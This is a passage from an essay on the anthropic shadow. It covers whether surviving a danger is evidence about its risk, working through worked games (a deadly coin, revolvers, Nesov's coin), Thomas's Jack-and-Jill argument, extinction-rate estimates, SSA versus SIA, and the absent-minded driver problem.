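King says he has not formalized the argument. The argument also concerns only acts, so it doesn't count against a shadow belief that never affects what anyone does. His worked example therefore makes the payoff depend directly on the player's forecast.

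### The deadly coin

A coin has one side marked "zero" and the other marked "one". The player thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair and that it always lands on zero. Before each flip, she reports a probability p that it will show one. If the result is x, she gets 1,000 × (1 − (p − x)²) units of utility, or utils. King pictures these as cookies for the player's friend Timmy. If the coin shows one, she dies and the game ends, but Timmy still gets his cookies. The formula is the squared-error score from the previous section, so she does best to report what she believes.

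Suppose she has seen seven zeros. A shadow reasoner still gives even odds to the two hypotheses, so she puts the probability of "one" at 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Under ordinary conditionalization, the odds are now 128 to 1 that the coin always lands on zero, because a fair coin shows seven zeros in a row with probability 1/128. The probability that the coin is fair is then 1/129, and the probability of "one" is 1/258.

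Before the game, the player can work out what she should report if she reaches this point. With probability 1/2 the coin always lands on zero, and with probability 1/2 × 1/128 = 1/256 it is fair and shows seven zeros. The eighth report therefore contributes

1,000 × [1/2 × (1 − p²) + 1/256 × (1 − p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2)]

to the value of her policy. This is largest when p + (2p − 1)/256 = 0, which gives p = 1/258. The policy that is best beforehand agrees with the ordinary update.

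| Zeros seen so far | Best forecast of "one" | Shadow forecast | Expected cost of the shadow forecast, judged before the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 utils |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 5.2 utils |
| 3 | 1/18 | 1/4 | 21.3 utils |
| 7 | 1/258 | 1/4 | 30.5 utils |

The last row accounts for her having only about a 50 percent chance of seeing seven zeros. If she sees them, she loses about 61 of a possible 1,000 utils by using the shadow forecast. Over the first eight flips, a shadow reasoner should expect to lose about 155 utils. She can calculate this before the game by her own standards, so she has a reason to replace her procedure.

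Suppose the player doesn't care about cookies that Timmy eats after her death, so a payoff counts only if she survives the flip it depends on. Then only the case x = 0 matters. She earns 1,000 × (1 − p²) in that case, so her best report is 0. Reporting 1/4 would earn her 937.5 utils instead of 1,000. She would report 0 whatever she believed about the coin, so this version no longer tests her beliefs, but it gives her no reason to report the shadow's figure.

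King says he would count it as evidence against his view if people who applied the shadow to personal risks, such as car crashes, consistently made better decisions than those who did not, provided that the shadow was not merely offsetting some other bias. He has not seen anyone apply the shadow this way except as a joke.

### Can a survivor use what she learns?

One critic of King calls the shadow trivially true and removes death from the problem to show this. A player fires a six-chamber revolver at an antique vase worth V. Between one and five chambers hold bullets, but she does not know how many, and she spins the cylinder before each shot. She earns R each time she fires on an empty chamber, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. She may stop before any shot and take the vase.

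The danger is the same in every round, so the only sensible strategies are to stop at once or never stop. If n chambers are loaded, a player who never stops can expect R × (6 − n)/n, so she should play only if this is more than V. The critic points out that a player who is still playing has seen only empty chambers. Given that she is still playing, the probability of this record is 1 whatever n is, so the critic concludes that she cannot learn n in time to use it.

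But she is more likely to be still playing if few chambers are loaded. If she starts with even odds between one loaded chamber and five, surviving one trigger pull makes the odds 5 to 1 that only one is loaded. Survival only makes her more willing to continue, which she already planned to do, so her plan does not change. Other commenters replied that she has still updated, even though her plan is the same.

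Another revolver game shows where the plan uses the update. The gun holds one bullet and has either two or six chambers, with equal probability, and the player spins the cylinder before each round. She gets 24 for surviving two rounds, 16.5 for stopping after she survives one, and nothing if she dies.

Her risk in the first round is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/3. If she survives, the probability that the gun has two chambers falls from 1/2 to 3/8, and her risk in the next round is 3/8 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1/6 = 7/24. Continuing is then worth 24 × 17/24 = 17, which is more than the 16.5 she gets by stopping. A shadow reasoner still puts the risk at 1/3, so she values continuing at 16 and stops.

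Before the game, the probability of surviving both rounds is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 25/36 = 17/36, so the plan to continue is worth 24 × 17/36 = 11.33. The plan to stop after one round is worth 16.5 × 2/3 = 11.00. The shadow reasoner can do the same arithmetic, so at this point she prefers the plan to continue and would give up as much as 0.33 to bind herself to it. Yet after surviving the first round, she stops.

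The plan to continue already takes into account the update from surviving the first round, so the agent doesn't have to revise it when that round goes well. If surviving one round were no evidence about the next, the probability of surviving both would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the plan to continue would be worth only 10.67, which is less than the value of stopping.

Survival can also reverse a choice when an agent is forced to play a round. Suppose she can take 16.5 or fire once for a prize of 24. At the start, firing is worth 16, so she declines. If she is forced to fire once and survives, firing again for the same prize is worth 17, so she should accept. A commenter raised the possibility of forced play, and the critic largely conceded the point.

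The critic has a better argument in a second vase game. Three of the six chambers always hold cartridges, but an unknown share b of the cartridges are blanks, which go off without harming the vase. In each round the player finds an empty chamber with probability 1/2, a blank with probability b/2 and a live round with probability (1 − b)/2. The critic divides the first two probabilities by the probability of staying in the game and estimates b from the results. As the game goes on, surviving players who use this method arrive at the true value of b.

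Suppose that either half the cartridges are blanks or all of them are, with equal probability, and that nine rounds have produced six empty chambers and three blanks. Players who survive the half-blank game find blanks in a third of their rounds on average, so the critic's method favours that game by about 5 to 3. But few players survive nine rounds of it. If 1,000 people play each game, about 21 in the half-blank game and 164 in the all-blank game will have exactly this record. The odds are therefore 8 to 1 that all the cartridges are blanks, and anyone who chose a betting policy beforehand would use those odds. The critic's method describes the survivors of each game correctly but leaves out how many there are, which is the same mistake as in the collider argument.

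### When survival is the only goal

In *No Anthropic Evidence*, Vladimir Nesov devised a game whose player only wants to live. Someone tosses a coin out of her sight and loads a gun if it lands tails. In each round the player can quit, but she then has a 75 percent chance of being shot on her way out, however the first coin landed. If she stays, she tosses her own coin. If it lands heads, nothing happens. If it lands tails, someone pulls the trigger, and she goes free if the gun is empty. Nesov asks whether she should quit after her coin has landed heads 1,000 times in a row.

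If she has seen only heads, the probability that the gun is loaded is still 1/2, even after 1,000 rounds. The first round has four equally likely combinations of the hidden coin and her own. When her coin lands heads, two remain, one with a loaded gun and one with an empty gun. The same reasoning applies to later rounds. It can seem that the gun must be loaded, since with a loaded gun she could only have seen heads, and that she should quit because she is bound to toss tails eventually. But a run of heads is just as likely with an empty gun. Her risk of death if she keeps playing is at most 50 percent, so she should continue.

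Survival is strong evidence in the revolver game but no evidence in Nesov's game, and the same rule gives both answers. The revolver player is more likely to survive a round with the safer gun, whereas the player in Nesov's game is equally likely to toss heads whether or not the gun is loaded. If she survived one round without seeing how her coin landed, the probability that the gun was loaded would fall to 1/3, because a loaded gun would have killed her half the time. Nesov concludes that the possibility of dying matters only if it affects the probability of what the survivor observed.

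Some commenters on *No Anthropic Evidence* argued that a player might still have a reason to quit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. Suppose that the player's own tosses are quantum events, so that she has copies in many branches, and that the hidden coin landed the same way in all of them. If every copy keeps playing, there is a 50 percent chance that nearly all of them live and a 50 percent chance that nearly all die. If every copy quits after a first toss of heads, 5/8 of them survive if the gun is empty and 1/8 if it is loaded.

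The expected share of survivors is 1/2 if they keep playing and 3/8 if they quit. Someone who cares mostly that some copies survive might still quit. For example, if she values outcomes by the square root of the surviving share, quitting is worth about 0.57 and playing 0.50. One commenter suggested that the feeling that 1,000 heads are evidence of danger might reflect a preference of this kind. That would explain the intuition without supporting the shadow, since the probability of a loaded gun remains 1/2. This explanation also requires copies whose fates the player values jointly, which the solitary roulette player does not have.

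### Afterlives, unseen coins and long tails

Several readers questioned whether King may replace death with a powerless existence. One said that your choice depends on what you expect to experience after death, because heaven and hell would have different utilities. King replied that the powerless existence begins only when all experience ends, so any afterlife is part of the game and the ghost appears after it. He regards an agent as a tree of decisions and death as the point where the tree stops. A learning program "dies" in this sense when its training episode ends, although its code still exists.

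Another reader proposed a game with several coins, each equally likely to be fair or to always show zero. The player dies only if all the coins show one. With two coins, the initial risk is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Suppose only the first coin shows one in the first round, and only the second coin shows one in the next. The player has survived twice, but she now knows that both coins are fair, so her risk has risen to 1/4.

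King accepts the calculation but denies that it involves a shadow. If the coins opened a box with a diamond in it instead of killing her, the same two rounds would raise her chance of getting the diamond from 1/16 to 1/4. Close calls can be ordinary evidence of danger, because they reveal how the danger works.

The two then discussed a version in which one coin stays hidden. Suppose the player knows that the visible coin is fair. If it shows zero, she would have survived whatever the hidden coin showed, so she learns nothing about that coin. If it shows one and she survives, the hidden coin must have shown zero. This doubles the odds that the hidden coin always shows zero rather than being fair, so the probability that it is fair falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The critic eventually agreed that a player with no information about a hidden coin should keep her prior for it, without adjusting for her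 survival.

The same critic was also thinking of dangers such as epidemics and wars, where small events are common and enormous ones rare. The record contains no events large enough to have killed everyone who kept it, and someone who fits a curve to the record may take their absence as proof that they cannot happen. King agrees that this would be a mistake but blames the fitting method, which causes the same problem when applied to stock markets or the work of security guards. He recommends a good prior and ordinary updating.

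For example, suppose a guard thinks that armed robberies happen at his bank either once every five years or once every fifty, on average. Ten years without a robbery have a probability of about 0.14 at the higher rate and 0.82 at the lower one, so they favour the lower rate by about 6 to 1. This factor is the same whether a robbery would have killed him or only lost him his job. It is small enough that a guard with good reason to expect frequent robberies should stay alert.

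### Long runs of lucky escapes

If a million collider failures would convince anyone that something strange was going on, it seems that one failure should count at least a little towards the same conclusion. King agrees that a long enough run of lucky escapes would be evidence, but says it would be evidence of a mechanism that protects people, which he calls an "anthropic angel". For example, Superman might think the collider dangerous and keep sabotaging it, or an incompetent cleaning company might keep breaking things.

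Such a mechanism will probably go on working, so each escape is a reason to expect another. A shadow reasoner instead becomes more afraid with every escape. King makes the same point about a forgetful man whose lucky fedora keeps returning through strange coincidences. Although the man cannot observe that he has lost the hat while he is wearing it, the coincidences give him no reason to worry more about it. After enough of them, he should suspect that something is protecting his hat.

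The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya seriously proposed that influences from the future might stop the collider. A comment on *not even wrong lhc edition* (2009) describes the test they wanted, in which the collider's organizers would agree in advance to obey a random draw with a tiny chance of restricting or ending the project. In one version, they would draw from a deck of 100 million hearts and one spade. This is a far better test than waiting for breakdowns, because complicated machines often fail for ordinary reasons, while drawing the spade would be very unlikely without some interference.

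Quantum immortality is another hypothesis of this type. It holds that you can only experience branches in which you survive, so you should always expect to survive. One of King's readers imagined spending an hour in a sealed box with a radioactive nucleus whose decay would kill him. The nucleus has a half-life of one minute, so his chance of surviving would be 1/2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. Physicists outside would also see him emerge if he survived, and King says they should then doubt that the experiment took place as described. If there was even a one-in-a-million chance that somebody forgot to put the nucleus in the box, the odds would now favor that explanation by about a trillion to one.

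King holds that his policy argument also applies to quantum immortality, provided you care about branches in proportion to their probabilities in standard quantum theory. Someone who gives no weight to branches in which she dies will choose differently, but she could have stated that preference before the experiment, and she has learned no more about the nucleus than the physicists have.

*Learning Russian Roulette* presents a harder problem for anyone who updates on survival. You remember playing many rounds with a six-chamber revolver and one bullet, and you have always survived, while about a sixth of everyone else's rounds have ended in death. Hypothesis A is that everyone has a 1/6 chance of dying in each round, and hypothesis B is that everyone else does but you are immune. Each round you survive multiplies the odds for B by 6/5. Neither SSA nor SIA prevents this update, since there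 is one of you on either hypothesis. Even if your prior for B was one in a trillion, after 152 rounds you should think immunity more likely than not, and after enough rounds you would be willing to play for a dollar.

The essay's author finds this absurd. You can test your immunity only by risking your life, so it seems you can never get evidence against B, and any agent who is not immune will keep playing until it dies. The author's intuition is that you should refuse another round.

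One answer, suggested by King's ghosts, is to count the worlds where you die. In those worlds your credence in B should fall to zero, although nobody is left to hold it. Your expected credence after the next round then equals your credence now, because the rise if you survive is balanced by the fall if you die. A commenter on *Learning Russian Roulette* made a similar point by counting players. If one person in a trillion is immune and a trillion people each try to play 152 rounds, about one will survive by luck and one because of immunity. If a trillion times as many people try to play twice as many rounds, there will be a trillion immune survivors for every lucky one. Almost all survivors will then be right to think they are immune, so the policy of believing this looks good beforehand, even though it will eventually kill the lucky one.

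The conclusion also affects behaviour less than it seems to. Someone who values her life highly would refuse to play the first round for a dollar. If she had survived 200 rounds, her risk of dying in another would be about 1 in 41,000. If she treats a risk of death as costing her $10 million times its probability, another round would cost her about $240, so she should still refuse. She would accept the dollar only after about 230 rounds. If even that seems reckless, the problem is the prior, which gave no probability to other explanations, such as a gun that is merely less likely to kill her.

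All these survivors were present when the danger began. King also discusses a story in which a council summons a hero to fight an enemy that the council's world has already survived 1,079 times. A reader pointed out that the hero and the council member Aerhien have different evidence. Aerhien has watched her world survive repeatedly, while the hero could only have arrived in a world that was still fighting. King agreed that the two should technically start from different priors, since the hero can consider hypotheses in which the danger begins only after he arrives.

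## Survival as evidence when nobody was there beforehand

People today are in the hero's position with respect to most of the past. Nobody now alive could have chosen a policy before the great asteroid impacts, and most people were born after the Cold War began. King concedes that his test does not strictly apply to such dangers, and says he is still puzzled by thought experiments that begin before the agent exists.

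His argument fails here for two reasons. It needs someone who makes a plan and later updates from the same prior, and no such person existed. It also imagines that people become powerless ghosts instead of dying. But if an eruption had wiped out life a million years ago, people living today would never have been born, so there would be nobody to turn into a ghost. Judging whether our survival is evidence of safety therefore requires a different argument.

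### The supervolcano model

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that the record of past catastrophes systematically understates the danger. In their simplest model, P is the chance that a supervolcano erupts in a given period, and Q is the chance that humanity survives the eruption.

The chance of an eruption that humanity survives is P × Q, and the chance of no eruption is 1 − P. Someone alive at the end of the period should therefore give an eruption during it a probability of

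PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, this comes to 0.05/0.55, or 1/11. The real chance is 5.5 times as high, a ratio that Ćirković and his co-authors call the overconfidence parameter. If Q is 0.01, the ratio is 50.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that the historical record gives no grounds for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

They see a possible example in a plot of known impact craters by size and age, which shows no very large recent ones. The one clear exception is Chicxulub, which is about 65 million years old. They argue that this gap doesn't show that such impacts are very unlikely, because nobody would be here to observe it if a body 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years. In theory the Moon keeps a better record because its craters erode far more slowly. But scientists cannot yet date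 enough of them precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusual bombardment about four billion years ago.

### What survival adds

The figure of 5.5 applies to someone who knows that P is 1/2 and wants to estimate the number of past eruptions. A geologist, by contrast, has counted the eruptions and wants to know P. Thomas argues that the correction does not apply to her.

He imagines a series of Earthlings, one in each generation, with a chance P of an eruption before each of them and a chance Q that life survives any given eruption. Jack is the nth Earthling. He knows Q, and the geological record shows him how often eruptions have happened. Thomas makes three claims about what Jack should conclude:

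- The survival of life for so long is evidence that P is low.
- Given that life has survived, the observed frequency is evidence that P is higher than that frequency.
- The two effects cancel, so Jack should believe that P is close to the observed frequency, provided that n is large.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose Jack is the eleventh Earthling, has found one past eruption, and thinks that P is either 1/2 or 1/11, with Q at 1/10. His record exactly matches what survivors would find on average if P were 1/2, so someone who applies the factor of 5.5 would suspect that P is 1/2. Jack can calculate the rest from the probability that life survives a single generation, which is 0.55 if P is 1/2 and about 0.918 if P is 1/11.

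| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/2 | Probability if P = 1/11 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives 11 generations | 0.14% | 39.1% | 281 to 1 for P = 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 38.6% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for P = 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for P = 1/11 |

Jack would reach the same odds if he learned the facts in the other order. The chance of exactly one eruption in 11 generations is 0.54 percent if P is 1/2 and 38.6 percent if P is 1/11, so the count favours the lower value by 72 to 1. Learning that life survived this eruption then leaves the odds unchanged, because the chance of surviving one eruption is 1/10 whatever P is.

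Thomas calls the error base-rate neglect. Suppose a doctor is 99.9 percent sure that a patient has a disease, and the test for it misses one case in a hundred but never gives a false alarm. A negative result is strong evidence of health, but the odds that the patient is ill are still about 10 to 1. Similarly, the frequency given survival favours a high P, but Jack's survival had already made a high P very unlikely.

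The general model in *Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas here. For N occasions on which a disaster has chance α of happening and chance β of being lethal, Ćirković and colleagues find that the probability of there being observers who see k past disasters is proportional to

αᵏ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ (1 − β)ᵏ

The analysis starts from a prior that gives all values of α and β equal weight. For any β below 1, the expression is largest when α equals the observed frequency, k/N.

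The shadow seems most plausible when every eruption is fatal. Jack then knows, before he looks at the record, that it will show no eruptions. Thomas thinks Jack should still be confident that P is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but so would an estimate of zero for a coin's chance of heads after 1,000 tosses that all landed tails. If every bias seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of heads on the next toss would be 1/1,002. One reader of Thomas's paper suggested that the sound idea behind the shadow is that an estimate of zero is too low, and that this applies equally to the chance of rain in a place where it has never rained.

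### Nets, centenarians and blue skies

Nick Bostrom uses a fishing net to introduce selection effects, and Thomas adapts the example. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but this tells her little or nothing about how many small fish there are, because her net can't hold them. Jack's position looks similar, since he couldn't find a fatal eruption in his own past.

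But Thomas points out that Sarah has two pieces of evidence, the catch and the holes in the net. If she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish, even though she could not have caught any small ones. Jack likewise has to consider what his existence shows before he considers what it allowed him to find.

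Thomas makes the same point with an example about centenarians. David seeks out ten who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, since he would have found such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, he would have strong evidence that the diet is good for the heart.

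Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, draws a similar distinction with wolves. A forest holds a pack of either five or ten, and someone has promised to show you a wolf. When you see one, you learn nothing about the size of the pack, because you were guaranteed to see one. Burock thinks our existence is likewise uninformative when physicists compare theories of the universe, since any theory they consider must be compatible with it. But a theory can be compatible with our existence and still make it unlikely. If P is 1/2, an eleventh Earthling is possible, but the chance that life will last long enough to produce one is only about 1 in 700.

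Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* models a planet where catastrophes kill nobody, but each has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. People under a blue sky will on average find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. They can still ignore the sky's colour when they estimate the rate, because once they have counted the catastrophes, the colour adds no further evidence.

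Jonas Moss objected that this leaves out what is special about survival. Nobody can observe a world in which they do not exist, so in his view a survivor should calculate only within the worlds that contain survivors. He compared the survivor's situation to being shown a world by someone who keeps drawing worlds until one has a blue sky. The blue sky would then be guaranteed, and only frequencies among blue-sky worlds would count. Crisford replied that if there is only one world, nobody draws again after a failure.

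He also asked Moss to consider two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If surviving taught her nothing about which gun she had, she would be willing to switch guns for a trivial reward before a second round. But switching means she must fire the dangerous gun once, so her chance of surviving both rounds is about 1 in 1,000, compared with about one half if she keeps the same gun. An outsider betting on survival would prefer a player who keeps her gun. Moss eventually withdrew his argument.

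Crisford applies the same reasoning to planets. Suppose the solar system had two habitable planets, and we knew that catastrophes were far more common on one of them, but not which. Someone who discounts our planet's quiet history because of the anthropic shadow might move to the more dangerous one. As with the guns, an outsider can see the mistake even if nobody on either planet existed before the danger began.

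### Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars

Thomas also uses an outsider, Jill, who is the nth Martian and lives at the same time as Jack. Mars has its own series of generations but no risk of extinction. Jill learns how eruptions work on Earth, how often they have happened and that none was fatal, and she wants to estimate P. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill would still have been there to find out.

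Thomas compares Jill with Jacob, who is measuring the bias of a coin. Each time the coin lands heads, there is a known chance that Jacob's dog barks, but it never does. Jacob should estimate the bias from the frequency of heads and ignore the dog's silence, because once he knows the number of heads, the chance of silence doesn't depend on the bias. Jill's evidence has the same form, with eruptions in place of heads and a fatal eruption in place of a bark. Thomas concludes that she should also trust the observed frequency of eruptions.

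The remaining question is whether Jack should reason differently because his existence depended on the eruptions. Thomas fills in the story so that Jack and Jill share almost all their evidence. Both know the history of Earth and Mars and that Jack and Jill exist, and each knows "I am either Jack or Jill". Jack also knows that he is Jack, but this would be evidence about P only if it were more likely on some values of P than on others. The natural view is that, given their shared evidence, he is equally likely to be Jack or Jill whatever P is. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no evidence about P.

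Thomas rejects the possible reply that Jack can be sure without looking that there were no fatal eruptions, while Jill cannot. Jack infers that there were none from how the eruptions work and from the fact that there is an nth Earthling, and Jill can make the same inference. Before Jack knew who he was, he also could not rule out being Jill.

One could also reply that rational people may be free to give "I am Jack" and "I am Jill" unequal probabilities that vary with P. Thomas rejects this, although he acknowledges that Brian Weatherson has argued against the kind of indifference Thomas relies on. Even if such probabilities are allowed, Jack's dependence on past eruptions would not require him to adopt them.

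This part of the argument shows only that Jack and Jill should agree, not that the frequency is the right estimate for either of them. That second claim depends on whether Jill may treat eruptions like tosses of Jacob's coin, even though eruptions affect how many people there are.

### Human extinction and vacuum decay

Two attempts to correct real estimates for the anthropic shadow have the same problem. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how likely natural causes are to end the human species in any given year. It leaves out dangers such as nuclear weapons, partly because a low natural rate would suggest that most of the risk comes from people.

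If the annual chance of extinction is a constant μ, the probability that humanity survives for t years is about e^(−μt). Thomas takes humanity to be about 200,000 years old. Surviving that long is about a million times more probable if the annual chance is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors worry that a species may need a long time before it can study its own past, in which case any species that can will find a long history of survival. To check how much this matters, they treat it as background knowledge that humanity lasted long enough to become an observer, and they count only its survival after that. If this took 190,000 of humanity's 200,000 years, the remaining 10,000 favour the lower rate by only 2 to 1. If it took all 200,000, humanity's survival provides no evidence about the rate.

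Thomas objects that lasting long enough to become an observer is itself evidence of a low rate. We know that humanity has survived for 200,000 years and became an observer within that time. The probability of this is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a species that survives that long becomes an observer. In the model, the second factor does not depend on μ, so the odds return to about a million to one.

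Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, consider events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy nearby planets and prevent new ones from forming. They argue that if observers need at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, the Earth's survival for that long cannot rule out even the possibility that a typical region is sterilized every thousand years.

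They therefore use the date of the Earth's formation. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe could prevent it. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, so they conclude with 95 percent confidence that the average time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years.

In this calculation, Tegmark and Bostrom treat the evolution of observers as background and count only the late formation of the planet as evidence. Thomas again counts all the evidence, including the evolution of observers. No catastrophe has reached us in 13.7 billion years. If catastrophes happen every τ billion years on average, the probability of this is e^(−13.7/τ), which is below 5 percent unless τ is at least about 4.5. The record therefore supports a safer universe on Thomas's approach than on Tegmark and Bostrom's.

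### The Cold War under SSA and SIA

Thomas avoids choosing between SSA and SIA. In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, Jessica Taylor asks what each implies about the Cold War. She had assumed that SSA would support the anthropic shadow if there were only one inhabited world, but found that she had applied SSA incorrectly.

She considers four equally likely kinds of world. The chance that a cold war would end in extinction is either 99 percent or 10 percent, and a cold war either happens or does not. A billion people live before the time of the war, and another billion live after it unless humanity dies out.

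Before you know when you live, SSA gives high risk a probability of 50 percent, because every world here contains observers. SIA gives a world that ends in extinction half the weight of one that doesn't, because it holds half as many people. The high-risk worlds have a total weight of 1/4 × 0.99 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0.01 + 1/4 = 0.376, and the same calculation gives the low-risk worlds a weight of 0.4875. SIA therefore gives high risk a probability of 43.6 percent.

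Now you learn that you live after a cold war. This rules out the worlds where humanity died and those where no cold war took place. The remaining high-risk worlds have a prior probability of 1/4 × 0.01, and the remaining low-risk worlds 1/4 × 0.90. Both kinds contain two billion people, so neither SSA nor SIA changes their relative weights. Under either rule, the odds are 90 to 1 for low risk and the probability of high risk falls to 1.1 percent, whereas a shadow reasoner would have left that probability unchanged.

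Taylor also reports an argument by Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave some survivors, who would rebuild. If nuclear wars were likely and many people lived after them, a randomly chosen person would probably find traces of an earlier one. Even someone who discounts our survival as evidence therefore has to explain why we find none.

The two rules disagree when the worlds still possible on your evidence have different populations. Suppose a low-risk world that survives the Cold War goes on to have 20 billion people in total, while a high-risk world that survives it soon suffers another disaster and ends with two billion. You know you belong to the second billion. Under SSA, this is ten times as likely in the smaller world, so the odds for low risk fall from 90:1 to 9:1. Under SIA, they stay at 90:1. This is the Doomsday argument again. Survival is still evidence of safety, but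 someone who uses SSA also has reason to expect a short future.

### Many planets

In a reply to Thomas, one reader described a case where SSA leaves survivors more worried than SIA does. Each planet has people in period 1, and also in period 2 if no catastrophe happens in between. The chance of a catastrophe is either 1/2 on every planet or 1/10 on every planet, and both are equally likely beforehand. You find yourself in period 2.

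With one planet, both rules give the higher risk a probability of 35.7 percent. With two planets, SIA gives the same answer, but SSA gives 38.5 percent. If the risk is high, the other planet has probably died out, leaving fewer observers, so each survivor is a larger share of them. Being one of the survivors is therefore a little less surprising on the high-risk hypothesis. The effect grows with the number of planets but remains limited unless the reference class is very narrow.

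| Rule used in period 2 | One planet | Two planets | Very many planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 35.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| SSA, everyone in the reference class | 35.7% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| SSA, only people in period 2 | 35.7% | 43.1% | 50% |

The last figure is the full anthropic shadow. If there are very many planets, some will have people in period 2 whether the risk is high or low. Someone who counts only those people is certain to be one of them either way, so she learns nothing about the risk from having survived. In Jack's position, she would ignore the 281 to 1 odds from survival and favour P = 1/2 by 3.9 to 1, and the correction by a factor of 5.5 would be right.

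Crisford reaches the same conclusion. He can derive the shadow only by assuming that there are many inhabited planets and that the reference class contains only observers at the same point in history as us. He finds the second assumption hard to accept because nobody knows what "the same point" means for aliens. It could mean 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after they began to use language. Bostrom himself rejects the Doomsday argument because it depends too much on the choice of reference class, and Crisford thinks the same objection applies equally to the shadow.

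A commenter on Taylor's essay proposed a more natural narrow reference class, people who think about anthropic reasoning. Most of them started after the Cold War, and a nuclear war would have destroyed the universities where they worked. This class restores the anthropic shadow only if there are many worlds, so that some of its members exist whatever the risk. Taylor's example has only one inhabited world. If humanity had died out there, the class would be empty, and SSA gives no weight to worlds with no observers in the class.

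Another participant in the discussion of Thomas's paper doubted that the 38.5 percent counts as a shadow. In period 1, someone who uses SSA with everyone in the reference class already gives the higher risk a probability of 57 percent, because people in period 1 make up a larger share of a population that dies young. Surviving to period 2 divides her odds of the higher risk by 2.1, compared with 1.8 under SIA. She ends up more worried than someone who uses SIA because she started out more worried, even though her survival reassures her more. The participant also constructed a rule that chooses a time at random before it chooses a world, which would leave her odds unchanged, but did not think anyone endorses it.

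The difference also depends on every planet having the same risk. If each planet is independently dangerous or safe, your planet's survival is only weak evidence about how many people live elsewhere, and SSA and SIA agree again. In that case, our long history is evidence that the Earth is safe. We can't infer from it that other planets are safe too, because we could only have evolved on a planet where life lasted long enough, however rare such planets might be.

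These results also make Tegmark and Bostrom's method more defensible. In a universe with very many regions, some observers will exist even if catastrophes are frequent. Someone who uses SSA with all of these observers in the reference class should then ask how likely a random observer is to live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth, which is essentially what Tegmark and Bostrom ask. Thomas's objection is decisive if there is only one planet, but in such a large universe it depends on rejecting SSA.

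### When credence should match a known chance

Thomas rejects a step that SSA relies on. Everyone agrees that if you know a coin is fair, you should normally be 50 percent confident that it will land heads. It is less clear whether this applies before or after you learn who you are.

In the coin toss between a world of 10 people and one of 100, each world has a chance of 1/2. Someone who uses SSA with everyone in the reference class assigns each world that probability only before she learns that she is number 7, while someone who uses SIA does so only afterwards. Nobody who updates on her number in the ordinary way can assign 1/2 at both times.

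Thomas is content to "let the chips fall where they may" in the "bizarre situation" of not knowing who, where or when you are, but he thinks that once people know who they are, they should match their credence in an outcome to its chance. Otherwise, he says, our ordinary reasoning about coins would depend on how their results affect the number of people. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin until the first ten people have been born. The seventh person could be holding that coin before the toss, and under SSA she should be 10/11 confident that it will land on the side that prevents any more births.

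Thomas's conclusion about Jill depends on this choice, and he expects it to be controversial. If her credences should match the chances before she learns who she is, eruptions are not like tosses of Jacob's coin, because a high P means fewer people will ever live. Learning that she is Jill would then favour a higher P. Jack would reason the same way, so the two would still agree, but both would expect more eruptions than the record suggests. Thomas observes that the literature on the anthropic shadow does not explicitly discuss when credence should match chance, although philosophers disagree about it elsewhere.

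His view has the advantage that nobody has to abandon the ordinary treatment of coins. The drawback is that someone who does not yet know her number must be only 1/11 confident that a fair coin will produce the small world. Thomas can set this aside because Jack and Jill both know who and where they are. A person who wakes up without knowing what day it is lacks some of that knowledge and may have to bet before she gets it.

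## Several copies or awakenings in one world

A sleeper who wakes without knowing the day may have exactly the same information at two awakenings in one week. The proof that planning and updating agree relies on this never happening within a single world. When it does, one choice takes effect more than once, and an agent with sensible probabilities can still add up the choice's results wrongly.

### The absent-minded driver

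Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he drives past both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so any rule he adopts applies at both.

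If he cannot randomize, he should always continue and settle for 1, because a driver who always exits does so at the first junction. He does better if he lets chance decide at each junction. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

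He then sets off and comes to a junction. He learns nothing new from this, since he was certain to reach one, but he now has to consider which one it is. If he made the same trip many times with this plan, he would see the first junction every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three in every five junctions he saw would be first junctions, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/5.

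Suppose he now chooses a new p for this junction and any that follow. If he is at the first, the whole trip is ahead of him and the new rule is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

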